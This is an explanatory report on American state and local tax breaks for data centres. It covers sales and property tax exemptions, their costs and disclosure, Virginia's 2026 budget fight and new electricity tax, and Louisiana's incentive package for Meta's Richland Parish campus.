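# Local tax breaks for data centres and the push to make builders pay for infrastructure

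## How data centres are taxed and what governments can waive

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. These buildings now hold most of the world's AI computing. Since about 2008, American states, counties and cities have competed for them by waiving taxes. By 2026, Georgia, Virginia and Texas each reported giving up at least $1 billion a year, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026), which drew on work by the watchdog group Good Jobs First. Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills that year to repeal or restrict the breaks, and eight states passed one, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Some governments have also begun to ask builders to pay for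 the power lines, water systems and roads that their sites need.

### What the buildings contain

A data centre building is a plain shell, much like a warehouse. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a Good Jobs First study (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), lists its contents: servers and their racks, data storage, power and network cabling, switches, batteries, standby generators, chillers, ventilation, fire protection, and a control room staffed around the clock. A hyperscale data centre is a very large one that serves a single technology company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. In a colocation data centre, the owner rents space and power to several customers.

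Most of the money spent on a data centre goes into servers and networking gear. In *State Taxation of Data Centers*, a Tax Foundation study, Jared Walczak says the structure, cooling plant and electrical systems last more than 20 years. Cloud companies replace their servers every five or six years, and AI operators often do so every three, because newer chips do more work in the same space. Walczak models a $1 billion data centre that pays sales tax at 7.52 percent, the national average of combined state and local rates. The tax comes to $58.3 million in the first year and $9.7 million in each later year. At that rate, taxable purchases are about $775 million in the first year and $129 million a year afterwards, so each later year's purchases equal about a sixth of the original ones. Walczak thinks an AI operator with a $5 billion centre could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment.

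Once built, a data centre needs few staff, mostly to monitor power and cooling and replace failed parts. *Data Centers* (McWard, 2026), a briefing for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), gives figures of up to 1,500 jobs during construction and roughly 10 to 20 permanent ones. Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers* cites an investigation with higher figures of up to 150 staff at the largest sites and 20 to 40 at others. Meta counts 400 support roles at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, which cost more than $2.5 billion, or over $6 million per job. Data centres also add jobs in the wider local economy. The Brookings Institution found that counties with major data centres had gained 2,000 to 4,000 private jobs six years on.

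Several mayors told Straight Arrow that they wanted data centres for the tax revenue and expected few jobs. Nathan Jensen, who studies tax incentives at the University of Texas at Austin, concluded that abatements are "undercutting exactly what you're trying to maximize."

### The taxes and who levies them

Forty-five states charge sales tax on what a company buys, and in most of them counties or cities add their own. A matching use tax applies to goods that a company buys elsewhere and brings into the state. A sales tax exemption for data centres removes the state tax, and often the local one, on their purchases, mainly servers.

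Counties, cities and school districts tax land and buildings, known as real property, each year. The tax is a percentage of assessed value, which may be far below what the owner paid. Many places also tax business personal property each year, meaning movable equipment such as servers. In an older count, the Tax Foundation found 43 states that included such equipment in the property tax base. Wisconsin has since abolished its tax, according to the law firm Vorys, and the Tax Foundation reports that Georgia and Nebraska exempt data-centre equipment for the first ten years or more.

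Data centres also pay smaller taxes on corporate profits and electricity, though electricity taxes can bring in a lot of money for a small town. De Soto, Kansas, which has 7,000 people and a current annual budget of $8.8 million, expects $10 million a year from its franchise fee and sales tax on the electricity that one proposed data centre would use.

States decide what their counties and cities may tax, so a legislature can waive taxes that would have gone to local governments. When a state certifies a data centre for a sales tax exemption, LeRoy and Tarczynska explain, the certificate typically covers the local share as well. Few states publish state and local losses separately, but Georgia does. Its localities expect to forgo $1.1 billion of the $2.5 billion total in fiscal 2026, according to a later Good Jobs First release carried by the news site AutoInformed. Texas waives only the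 state tax for smaller qualifying projects, but also waives the local tax if a company commits at least $500 million and meets several other tests.

A county that waives property tax may also waive the school district's share. Morrow School District in Oregon lost $18 million in 2024 through tax breaks for Amazon's data centres, according to *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*, a guide by the AI Now Institute for opponents of such deals.

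### The instruments

A tax abatement is a government's agreement to waive all or part of a tax, usually property tax, for a set number of years. Officials negotiate many abatements one project at a time. Most sales tax exemptions are set by statute and open to any project that meets the conditions. Those conditions vary widely. Tax Notes (2023), a trade journal, found a minimum investment of $2 million in parts of Maryland and $250 million in Illinois. Legislators wrote most of these thresholds when data centres were far smaller, so nearly every new one qualifies. LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state in 2025 that capped the yearly cost.

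Under a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), a company makes a negotiated payment that replaces some or all of a waived property tax. The payment is usually much smaller than the tax, as the AI Now Institute points out. Under tax-increment financing (TIF), the company still pays property tax, but the government uses the extra tax from the new development to repay the cost of building the development's infrastructure. Until it has repaid that cost, schools and other services may receive little of the new money.

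Some contracts include a clawback, which lets the government recover the tax break if the promised jobs or investment do not appear. Many programmes have none, according to the Governmental Accounting Standards Board's standard *Tax Abatement Disclosures* (2015).

Governments usually report the cost of these tax breaks as forgone revenue, which is the tax a company would have owed, without the break, on what it actually built or bought. That can overstate the loss, because some of the projects might have gone elsewhere. The but-for share is the share of subsidised projects that would not have come without the subsidy. Suppose a state waives $60 million for each of ten data centres and the but-for share is 30 percent. Forgone revenue is $600 million. Seven of the ten would have come and paid the tax anyway, so the state has given up $420 million to attract the other three, or $140 million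 each, before counting any other taxes those three pay.

### What a break is worth

Property tax breaks run for years, and a dollar that a company saves in year ten is worth less to it than a dollar today. The usual measure is therefore present value:

PV = Σₜ (wₜ × τ × Aₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here wₜ is the share of the tax that the government waives in year t, τ is the tax rate, Aₜ is the assessed value that year, and r is the discount rate. The sum covers every year of the agreement.

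A hypothetical county taxes equipment at 4 percent of assessed value and waives the whole tax on servers that cost $1 billion. It assesses the servers at 50 percent of their cost in the first year, then at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over the next four.

| Year | Assessed value | Tax at 4 percent | Discounted at 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $20 million | $19.0 million |
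| 2 | $400 million | $16 million | $14.5 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $12 million | $10.4 million |
| 4 | $200 million | $8 million | $6.6 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $4 million | $3.1 million |
| Total | | $60 million | $53.6 million |

Before discounting, five years of property tax come to $60 million, the same as a single 6 percent sales tax on the purchase. The sales tax exemption is worth the full $60 million because the company saves it on the day of purchase. The property tax break is spread over five years, so it is worth $53.6 million at a discount rate of 5 percent and $48.4 million at 10 percent. If the county discounts at 5 percent and the company at 10 percent, the county gives up $5.2 million more in present value than the company gains.

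The assessment schedule matters as much as the tax rate. Loudoun County, Virginia, uses the schedule in the example but continues to tax 10 percent of cost for as long as the owner keeps the machine. Santa Clara County, California, taxes 73, 47 and 30 percent of value in the first three years, according to Walczak. Those three years add up to as much as all five years in the table.

How often an owner replaces servers also affects the tax bill. Over 15 years, an owner who buys $1 billion of servers every five years would owe $180 million under either the sales tax or the equipment tax. If the owner instead buys every three years and removes the old machines from the county, the sales tax rises to $300 million and the equipment tax to $240 million. Sales tax exemptions have therefore become more valuable as operators have turned to AI and replaced servers more often, even where the law hasn't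 changed.

### Power, water and roads

A data centre also needs public infrastructure. The 600-megawatt data centre proposed for De Soto would, at full load, draw about as much power as half a million American homes. A site that large needs its own substation, new transmission lines and often new generation. By default, the electric utility builds the lines and power stations and recovers the cost from all its customers through rates that state regulators approve, although the data centre normally pays for at least part of its own connection. The local water utility and its ratepayers pay for water mains, treatment works and sewers. Counties and states pay for roads, and local taxpayers pay for fire services. Many localities charge developers impact fees for hookups. According to Walczak, these fees sometimes closely match the cost and sometimes serve only to raise money.

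These defaults matter more when a government grants an abatement, because it gives up the revenue that would have paid for the roads and the firefighters. Some governments also promise to build infrastructure as part of the deal. GASB gives the example of a government that abates the property tax on an office complex and agrees to build the streets around it.

Several instruments shift the cost back to the builder. A large-load tariff sets electricity rates and contract terms that apply only to very large customers. State definitions of such customers range from 20 to 100 megawatts, according to McWard. The tariff may include a minimum demand charge, which bills the customer for a fixed share of its reserved power capacity whether or not it uses the power. A community benefits agreement is a binding contract in which a developer promises a locality payments, works or limits. Towns also bargain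 for individual contributions. Meta put $11 million into Altoona's water infrastructure, and De Soto is seeking a similar $10 million pledge from its developer.

### Whether a sales tax exemption is a subsidy

Some tax specialists argue that the largest of these breaks, the sales tax exemption, is not a tax break at all. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, Walczak (2026) argues that sales tax should be charged only once, to the final buyer. If a company pays tax on its servers, it passes the cost on to customers, who then pay sales tax on prices that already include some. Economists call this tax pyramiding, and most dislike it.

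Walczak counts 46 states that exempt manufacturing machinery by right or have no sales tax, while only New York and West Virginia exempt the equipment of all data centres by right. The Texas exemption for manufacturers costs $11.5 billion a year, many times what the state forgoes on data centres, and meets no opposition.

LeRoy and Tarczynska reply in effect that data-centre companies are the end users of what they buy and would normally owe the tax. This is a weak answer, since nobody buys racks of servers for personal use. A better objection is that much of what data centres produce also escapes sales tax, including cloud services for businesses and free services funded by advertising, so taxing the servers may be the state's only chance to collect anything. Walczak responds that free services make up only about 15 percent of output, admittedly a rough guess, and that a tax on servers also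 falls on everything else.

Walczak has the stronger argument on how a sales tax should be designed. But legislators mostly defended these exemptions as a way to win projects, and attached investment and job targets to them, so it seems fair to ask whether they got the projects for the money. The pyramiding argument also doesn't justify property tax abatements, and Walczak calls targeted breaks on land and buildings "difficult to justify". The Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* similarly recommends keeping the equipment exemptions and repealing unjustified breaks that other businesses do not get.

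The subject is chiefly American for the same reason. Most other rich countries levy a value-added tax, which businesses reclaim on their purchases, so there is no sales tax on servers to waive. (A few Canadian provinces still have American-style sales taxes.) Local governments abroad also tend to depend less on property taxes that they set themselves. Some foreign governments give data centres breaks on other taxes instead. Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres in 2017 and ended the concession in 2023, and several Indian states waive stamp duty and electricity duty.

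### How many states offer incentives

Published counts of states differ because they include different kinds of incentives. NCSL counts only dedicated incentives, those a state wrote for data centres. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026) gave NCSL's total as 37 states in February 2026, all with at least a sales tax exemption, and McWard gave it as 38 in May. The extra state is probably Montana, which has no sales tax and cuts property tax instead. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counts 40 states with "some sort of subsidy", which includes special utility rates and income tax credits.

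Walczak also counts 38 states, but the match is a coincidence. That count combines states that exempt data-centre equipment with states that have no general sales tax to waive, such as Delaware and New Hampshire.

The best count of states with dedicated data centre incentives is 38 as of May 2026, but it is already going out of date. Maine has since excluded data centres that begin operating on or after August 1, 2026 from its incentives, according to Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives*, and Arizona and Ohio have paused their exemptions for new applicants.

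### What governments must disclose

The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules for American state and local governments. Its Statement 77, which took effect for financial years beginning after December 15, 2015, requires governments to report the taxes they abate in the notes to their annual accounts. It defines a tax abatement as an agreement in which a government promises to forgo tax revenue it is otherwise entitled to, and the recipient promises to do something afterwards that benefits the government or its citizens.

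The notes must give the gross amount waived that year, the tax concerned, the conditions, any clawback, and any other commitments the government made, such as building roads. A government must also report revenue it loses through another government's agreement, so a school district should show what it lost to the county's tax breaks. Good Jobs First points out that governments don't have to name the recipients, say how many agreements they have or project the cost in future years.

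In April 2026 Good Jobs First found that 14 states did not disclose what their data-centre tax breaks cost: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. The group believes most of these omissions violate GASB's rules.

A state could contest that interpretation. GASB deliberately excluded from its rule broad exemptions that belong to general tax policy, and programmes in which the government commits itself only after the company has acted. LeRoy and Tarczynska answer that data-centre exemptions do rest on agreements. Their case is strong where a company signs a memorandum promising investment and jobs and then has years to deliver. Tax Notes describes certification as forward-looking in this way, with Florida allowing five years from the start of construction. Their case is weaker where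 a company only has to pass a threshold and claim the exemption. An exemption by right, of the kind Walczak wants, would involve no agreement, so the rule would not cover it.

Other states cite confidentiality. South Carolina stopped publishing its figure starting with its fiscal 2024 report, saying that too few companies qualified, according to the radio station WRHI (2026). Good Jobs First argues that one statewide total cannot expose any single company, but if only two companies claimed the tax break, each could subtract its own share from the total and learn the other's. Statement 77 allows a government to omit information that the law forbids it to publish, as long as it identifies the law.

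States can report lost tax revenue even when some figures are confidential. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) Statement No. 77* page has a spreadsheet of estimated losses for each locality, with confidential figures replaced by a "D". Indiana once withheld its figures, citing the small number of claimants, but has since disclosed $655 million in waived sales tax as of 2025. More than 83 percent of that year's benefit went to Amazon.

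## How Virginia exempts servers from sales tax while Loudoun County taxes them

Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, has more than 660 data centres. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily (2025) places most of them in Loudoun and Prince William, two counties near Washington. The state charges no sales tax on the servers in these buildings, but the counties tax them every year as business personal property.

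If a company buys $1 billion of servers for a building in Loudoun, the exemption waives all of the sales tax. The rate in Northern Virginia is 6 percent, of which 4.3 points go to the state, 0.7 to the region and 1 to the locality, so the state forgoes $43 million, the region $7 million and the county $10 million. The county then taxes the servers as they age, collecting $60 million over five years on its assessment schedule and at the illustrative 4 percent rate used earlier. That is $50 million more than it forgoes, from the servers alone. Much of the argument in Virginia is about this split, because the state gives up the most sales tax and gets none of the property tax.

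### From one project to a general exemption

Virginia's General Assembly created the sales tax exemption in 2008 for a single project. Officials expected it to cost $2.1 million in 2009, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Richmond think tank that has proposed ending or limiting it. A broader version took effect in 2010, the starting date most news accounts give. When legislators renewed the exemption in 2016, its forecast cost for 2021 was $56.6 million. Companies reported saving $673.5 million in fiscal 2022, about twelve times the 2021 forecast.

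To qualify, an operator must generally invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the prevailing local wage (Wingfield 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). In economically distressed areas, the thresholds fall to $70 million and 10 jobs (Broadband Breakfast, *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff*). The operator agrees to its investment and job targets in a memorandum of understanding with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state agency that recruits employers.

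Virginia's sales tax exemption covers servers, routers, the software that runs them, chillers and backup generators. It also covers replacements and upgrades, so a company that has qualified pays no sales tax when it refreshes its equipment. Tenants in a colocation data centre can use the exemption too. It does not cover the building or software that a company buys separately.

These thresholds now exclude very few large projects. In fiscal 2025, 56 companies claimed the exemption on $33.2 billion of purchases. They spent an average of $592 million each on equipment alone that year, nearly four times the minimum investment.

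The exemption runs to June 30, 2035, but in 2023 legislators added two extensions for the largest investors. An operator that invests $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs can keep the exemption until 2040, and one that reaches $100 billion and 2,500 jobs can keep it until 2050. All participating companies together reported investing about $117 billion in the four years to June 2025, so only a few hyperscale companies are likely to reach the higher threshold. Amazon Web Services also won a separate state grant, although the company and the state had not yet signed the agreement when the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's research agency, reviewed it for *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025).

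### What the exemption costs

Companies report their savings to the state each year, and the tax department publishes the totals every two years. Virginia's fiscal year ends on June 30.

| Fiscal year | Tax saved, as companies reported it | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $673.5 million | |
| 2023 | $903.5 million | 34 percent |
| 2024 | $1,292.5 million | 43 percent |
| 2025 | $1,941.4 million | 50 percent |

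The latest two figures come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Neither the department nor the development agency independently checked the companies' numbers.

Many news reports, including Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026), instead give $1.6 billion for 2025, most likely because they leave out the local share of the tax. The department's $1,941.4 million includes state, regional and local tax, which together equal 5.85 percent of exempt purchases. The local tax is 1 percent of those purchases, or $332 million, and subtracting it leaves $1.61 billion. The state's own 4.3 percent tax would come to about $1.43 billion.

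JLARC's published totals also vary depending on whether they include local tax. For fiscal 2023, it reported $928.6 million with local tax included and $685 million for state tax alone, a figure that appears in JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*. For fiscal 2024, Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) gives JLARC's state-only figure as $1 billion, against the $1.29 billion that companies reported. Comparing one year's state-only figure with another year's total would give a misleading picture of how fast the cost is growing.

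State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, $1.35 billion in 2028 and up to $1.79 billion by 2032, according to *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026). The 2027 figure is lower than the state's own share of the cost in 2025, when purchases had just grown by half in a year. Given the forecasts of 2008 and 2016, it would be unwise to treat the 2027 figure as an upper limit.

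Virginia's agencies also disagree about what the state gets back. The development agency estimated the tax that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 would generate over five years each. It arrived at $5.35 billion, or $1.70 for every dollar of the exemption. Two-thirds of that money goes to localities, mostly as property tax:

| | Five-year estimate |
|---|---|
| State tax revenue | $1.72 billion |
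| Local tax revenue | $3.63 billion |
| Sales tax waived, state and local | $3.23 billion |

JLARC counts only state revenue and estimates a much lower return. In December 2024 it estimated that the state got back 48 cents for each dollar waived. Its November 2026 estimate was 22 cents, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Data centres saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, while the business attracted by the exemption generated $179.4 million a year in state tax. One likely reason for the low return is that the state earns most of its data-centre revenue from workers' income and spending. In fiscal 2025, exempt purchases rose by 53 percent while direct jobs rose by 18 percent, to 9,395.

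A return of 22 cents means a loss of 78 cents only if companies would have bought the same servers in Virginia anyway. JLARC has usually assumed that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere. If so, the state would have collected about $81 million a year in sales tax without the exemption, less than the $179.4 million it actually got. If less than roughly 80 percent would have gone elsewhere, the state would have done better to charge the tax. Neither dollar figure counts local revenue or the cost of public services.

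### How Loudoun taxes the same machines

AOL, Loudoun's first large internet company, arrived in 1997. The fibre-optic network that grew around it drew data centres to the area now known as Data Center Alley. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) counts more than 25 million square feet of data centres in operation there and another 4 million under construction.

Loudoun County assesses a server at 50 percent of its cost in the first year, falling to 10 percent in the fifth year and staying there. Virginia localities can set a tax rate for data-centre equipment that differs from their general rate for business property, and some do.

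Data centres provide 40 percent of Loudoun's tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. The county's economic development director credits them with supporting its schools and keeping other taxes low. A county that collects more tax on servers can fund the same budget with a lower tax rate on houses. JLARC had earlier found that data centres supplied up to 31 percent of tax revenue in some localities.

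The danger for the county is that this tax base shrinks quickly unless companies keep buying. Suppose that Loudoun's data centres buy $1 billion of servers every year and scrap them after five. The county would then be taxing five generations of servers at once, with a combined assessed value of $1.5 billion. If purchases stopped, the older machines would lose value on schedule with nothing to replace them:

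| Years without new purchases | Assessed value | Tax at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.5 billion | $60 million |
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $40 million |
| 2 | $0.6 billion | $24 million |
| 3 | $0.3 billion | $12 million |
| 4 | $0.1 billion | $4 million |

In practice, owners would probably keep some of the old machines running, and the 10 percent floor would slightly reduce the loss. A complete halt in purchases is also an extreme case. If purchases only halved, the county would lose a sixth of its equipment tax in the first year and half of it by the fifth. Some of the 40 percent comes from land and buildings, which hold their value better. But even if equipment made up only half of that 40 percent, a year without purchases would cost Loudoun nearly 7 percent of its tax revenue. A county that lowered its homeowners' rate during a boom might have to raise it again just as its largest taxpayers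 were cutting back.

Loudoun also made new data centres harder to build in 2025, when it changed its zoning rules to require special approval after a public hearing. Previously, staff could approve many of them administratively. The change limits the growth the county has become used to, but it doesn't threaten the revenue from existing sites, whose owners will go on replacing servers.

If Virginia restored the sales tax on servers, Loudoun would gain $10 million on each $1 billion of servers that companies still bought there. But it would lose $60 million of property tax, at the illustrative rate, on each $1 billion that went elsewhere. The county would be worse off if companies moved more than about one-seventh of their purchases. The state could lose a much larger share of purchases before its own sales tax gain disappeared.

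### The 2026 budget dispute

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in 2026, and they fought over the exemption mostly among themselves. On February 22 the two chambers' money committees advanced rival budgets. The Senate's version set the exemption to end on January 1, 2027, more than eight years early, and its leaders called the date "firm as concrete", according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The House budget left the exemption unchanged. House Democrats wanted to extend it and require companies to meet clean-energy standards in return.

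Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee, led the campaign for repeal. Lucas argued that some of the world's richest companies should pay their share while households struggled with rising costs. Scott Surovell, the Senate majority leader, told Henrico Citizen that data centres need new transmission lines and power stations, and that other electricity customers share the cost.

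Governor Abigail Spanberger and House leaders disagreed, saying that Virginia had made a promise. Diaz and Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Spanberger's office did not want to be seen "going back on Virginia's commitments" to companies that had already invested in the state. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said repeal would "effectively halt investment". Delegates and business groups also worried about the state's reputation, according to *Virginia House and Senate clash over data center tax breaks* (Janney, 2026).

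The argument that Virginia should keep its promise is a good one for existing data centres. Under the statute, a company that opened a building in 2022 could expect to pay no sales tax on replacement servers until 2035. It can't move the building, which will last more than 20 years. That also makes the company tempting to tax, because it will probably keep buying servers whatever the state does. The argument is much weaker for a company that hasn't built anything yet, and Virginia could have closed the exemption to newcomers while honouring it for everyone else. Ohio and Arizona paused theirs for new applicants.

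In an interview quoted in WHRO's *Negotiators reveal $207B Virginia budget compromise* (2026), Spanberger also defended the exemption by saying that data centres still pay "local sales tax and local property tax". They do pay local property tax, which is important, but the claim about local sales tax is misleading because the tax department counts that tax among the revenue the exemption gives up.

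The two budgets were about $1 billion apart, according to Cardinal News (2026), and the regular session ended in March without a deal. Legislators returned for a special session on April 23 and recessed within hours. In May, dozens of union electricians came to Lucas's committee to ask senators to keep the exemption. Lucas answered that the 2,500 jobs under discussion would require 40 more data centres "with no way to provide the power, the water", according to WMRA (2026).

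By early June, Lucas and Luke Torian, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said talks were going well. They met Spanberger on June 5, and the talks collapsed. Lucas began calling the governor "Data Center Diva" and the House speaker, Don Scott, "Amazon Don", according to Virginia Scope. Without a budget by July 1, the state government would have had to shut down for the first time in its history.

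On June 16 the Senate dropped its demand for repeal. A Senate committee instead proposed a fee on data centres' diesel backup generators of $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending on capacity and emissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The fee would have raised about $1.7 billion over two years. By the night of June 19 negotiators had settled on a smaller tax on electricity, which Governor Spanberger claims she first proposed that spring. Both chambers passed the budget on June 22, the Senate by 23 votes to 16 and the House by 71 to 22. They approved her amendments a week later, and she signed the budget on June 30, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

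Lucas's original plan to repeal the exemption would have raised $550 million in fiscal 2027 and $1.3 billion in 2028, including money earmarked for schools and transport, according to a Senate estimate cited in the Commonwealth Institute's *Policy Choices to Protect and Increase Investment in Virginia Communities* (2026). That total of $1.85 billion exceeds the $1.2 billion the deal raises over two years. WHRO says the deal raises more than the original plan, which it puts at $977 million, but that figure probably leaves out the earmarked money. Repeal would also have continued to bring in money after 2028, when the electricity tax expires.

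The Senate's estimate for 2028 is nearly as large as the forecast cost of the exemption that year, so the Senate must have assumed that companies would keep buying almost as many servers. That seems reasonable for a year or two, since most of the buyers would already have buildings to fill, but over a longer period it is hard to reconcile with JLARC's 90 percent figure. The industry's warning of a halt in investment seems less plausible in the short term, since Amazon bought land for another Virginia data centre in March, while the Senate was still threatening repeal.

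### How the electricity tax works

From July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2028, data-centre operators owe $0.011 for each kilowatt-hour they use. The enacted law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), applies to facilities with at least one megawatt of power and cooling capacity. It covers electricity from any supplier as well as electricity a company generates for itself, so installing gas turbines doesn't avoid the tax. Whoever is responsible for the utility account pays, and the supplier lists the tax separately on the bill. An operator with its own generators reports its usage every quarter and pays the tax directly to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities.

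The state may keep no more than $600 million a year. Dividing that by the rate gives the consumption at which the tax reaches its cap:

$600,000,000 ÷ $0.011 per kWh ≈ 54.5 billion kWh, or 54.5 terawatt-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is an average load of about 6.2 gigawatts. The General Assembly estimated that the tax would raise $600 million each year. Its budget writers therefore expected Virginia's data centres to use at least that much power from the start.

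Operators go on paying the full rate after the state reaches the cap. The commission puts the excess into a separate fund, takes out its administrative costs and refunds the rest the following fiscal year, without interest. Each operator's refund is proportional to the tax it paid. Ignoring the administrative costs, the tax would work out as follows:

| Electricity used in the year | Average load | Tax collected | Refunded | Net tax per kWh |
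|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 TWh | 4.6 GW | $440 million | None | 1.10 cents |
| 54.5 TWh | 6.2 GW | $600 million | None | 1.10 cents |
| 70 TWh | 8.0 GW | $770 million | $170 million | 0.86 cents |
| 90 TWh | 10.3 GW | $990 million | $390 million | 0.67 cents |

Above 54.5 terawatt-hours, then, the industry as a whole pays nothing more for using more power. A company that expands pays more, but its expansion lowers the other companies' combined net bill by the same amount. That is odd for a tax that supporters justified by the strain that growing demand puts on the grid. The revenue also goes into the state's general fund, which helps pay for things like teachers' raises, and none of it is set aside for the power lines that Surovell complained about.

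The companies that pay the tax are somewhat different from those that benefit from the exemption. Older data centres that buy little new equipment pay it, as does the roughly 10 percent of the industry that does not use the exemption. In a colocation building, the tenants may buy the servers tax-free while the owner holds the electricity account. The owner has to recover the tax through the rent, and Wingfield advises companies to check whether their leases allow this.

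At its cap, the tax's revenue equals 46 percent of what finance staff expect the exemption to cost in fiscal 2027, and 31 percent of the $1.94 billion that companies reported saving in 2025. The cap is fixed, but the exemption costs more with every purchase of servers. Unless legislators renew the tax, they will have to raise another $1.2 billion elsewhere or cut spending in the next two-year budget.

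Neither side liked the outcome much. Josh Levi, who runs the Data Center Coalition, said the tax would drive away investment and tarnish Virginia's reputation as a reliable partner. Victoria Higgins of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network complained that the state was still handing hundreds of millions of dollars to some of the world's wealthiest companies. The budget also includes a framework for noise standards, rules on water cooling and new reporting requirements.

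### The review of the exemption

As part of the deal, legislators told their Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy to study the exemption and report by December 15, 2026. The subcommittee has six members from each chamber, with Torian as chair and Lucas as vice-chair. According to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy* page, it must recommend "mechanisms to provide direct revenue to the state from the data center industry". It must also review the options in JLARC's 2024 study, which were to extend the exemption and keep the industry growing, let it expire and slow the growth, or change its terms to balance the two.

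At the first meeting, in August, the industry made the same argument that Walczak makes nationally. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition compared the exemption to Virginia's exemption for manufacturers, WTVR (2026) reported. By the October 26 meeting, some House members sounded closer to the Senate's position. Vivian Watts, who chairs the House Finance Committee, called the industry a "Trojan horse" and said "We have leverage we never had before", according to *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (Kutner, 2026). Two weeks later, JLARC presented its estimate of 22 cents on the dollar.

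Public opinion has moved in the same direction. The share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a data centre in their area fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent by 2026, according to figures cited by The Commonwealth Institute. Danica Roem, a Democratic senator from Prince William County, plans to propose repeal again in 2027. The subcommittee's recommendations were still pending in early December.

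## What Louisiana offered Meta in Richland Parish

In early 2024, Meta asked Louisiana to create a sales tax exemption for servers like the one Virginia had offered for more than a decade before the AI boom. The company was considering Richland Parish, a farming county in the north-east of the state, for its largest data centre. Richland has about 20,000 people and is one of the state's poorest parishes. It lost 11 percent of its farms between 2017 and 2022, according to TechRadar.

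Meta announced the project in December 2024 as a $10 billion campus of 4 million square feet, with construction to continue through 2030, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*. By March 2026 the reported cost was $27 billion (Goldman, 2026, *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*). In July Meta raised its commitment to more than $50 billion, for nearly 10 million square feet and 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the average electricity load of New York City. Meta named the campus's main AI cluster Hyperion, and most people now use the name for the whole site.

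### How the state made the deal

Meta's executives visited Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest electric utility, in January 2024, looking for empty land and a great deal of power. In February they met Governor Jeff Landry and told him the project would not go ahead without a sales tax exemption for servers and equipment. Riegel (2025) describes what happened next in *The behind-the-scenes story*, based on interviews with 12 participants.

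The legislature couldn't take up tax exemptions in its 2024 regular session, but it could pass rebates. Phillip DeVillier, the House speaker, told Representative Chris Turner that he had to "hijack" Turner's bill for a rebate on rural broadband equipment and couldn't explain why. DeVillier and the state's revenue secretary then rewrote the bill to cover data centres. Only one member of the House Appropriations Committee seemed to notice the change, and the bill passed easily. Governor Landry signed it in June, and legislators turned the rebate into an exemption at a special session in November.

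Landry had made cabinet secretaries and key legislators sign non-disclosure agreements. The parish assessor signed one too, before working out what the tax breaks would mean for Meta. Turner eventually learned the company's name but couldn't answer other legislators' questions about it. Many of them probably voted for an open-ended tax break without knowing which company had asked for it or how much the company planned to spend.

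The state already owned a suitable 1,440-acre site, which it had bought in 2006 in the hope of attracting a Toyota factory. State law barred it from selling the land without public bidding, so it gave Meta a long lease and promised to work on changing the law. The parish board that should have issued the property tax agreement was defunct, so negotiators asked a finance authority from another part of the state to do it instead. Parish officials reportedly approved the tax breaks in July 2024, five months before the public announcement. The named recipient was Laidley LLC, a Delaware company that turned out to be a Meta affiliate.

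Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's development agency, recalled Meta's position as "If you don't have this, we will not consider your state" (Lake, 2026, *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*). A company has every reason to say that in a negotiation, but the threat was fairly credible because Texas, Mississippi, Arkansas and Alabama already offered similar tax breaks.

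### The tax package

The largest item in Louisiana's offer is a 20-year sales tax exemption for data centres built before 2029. Meta's campus also receives property tax relief through a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) agreement. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reported the terms for the second phase after the July expansion.

| Support | Terms |
|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | State and local tax on servers, chillers and electrical equipment, plus construction materials for the second phase |
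| PILOT for the second phase | 60 percent off property tax by 2032 if Meta creates 300 permanent jobs, rising to 80 percent at 500 jobs |
| Quality Jobs programme | State incentive tied to new jobs, which officials expected Meta to use |
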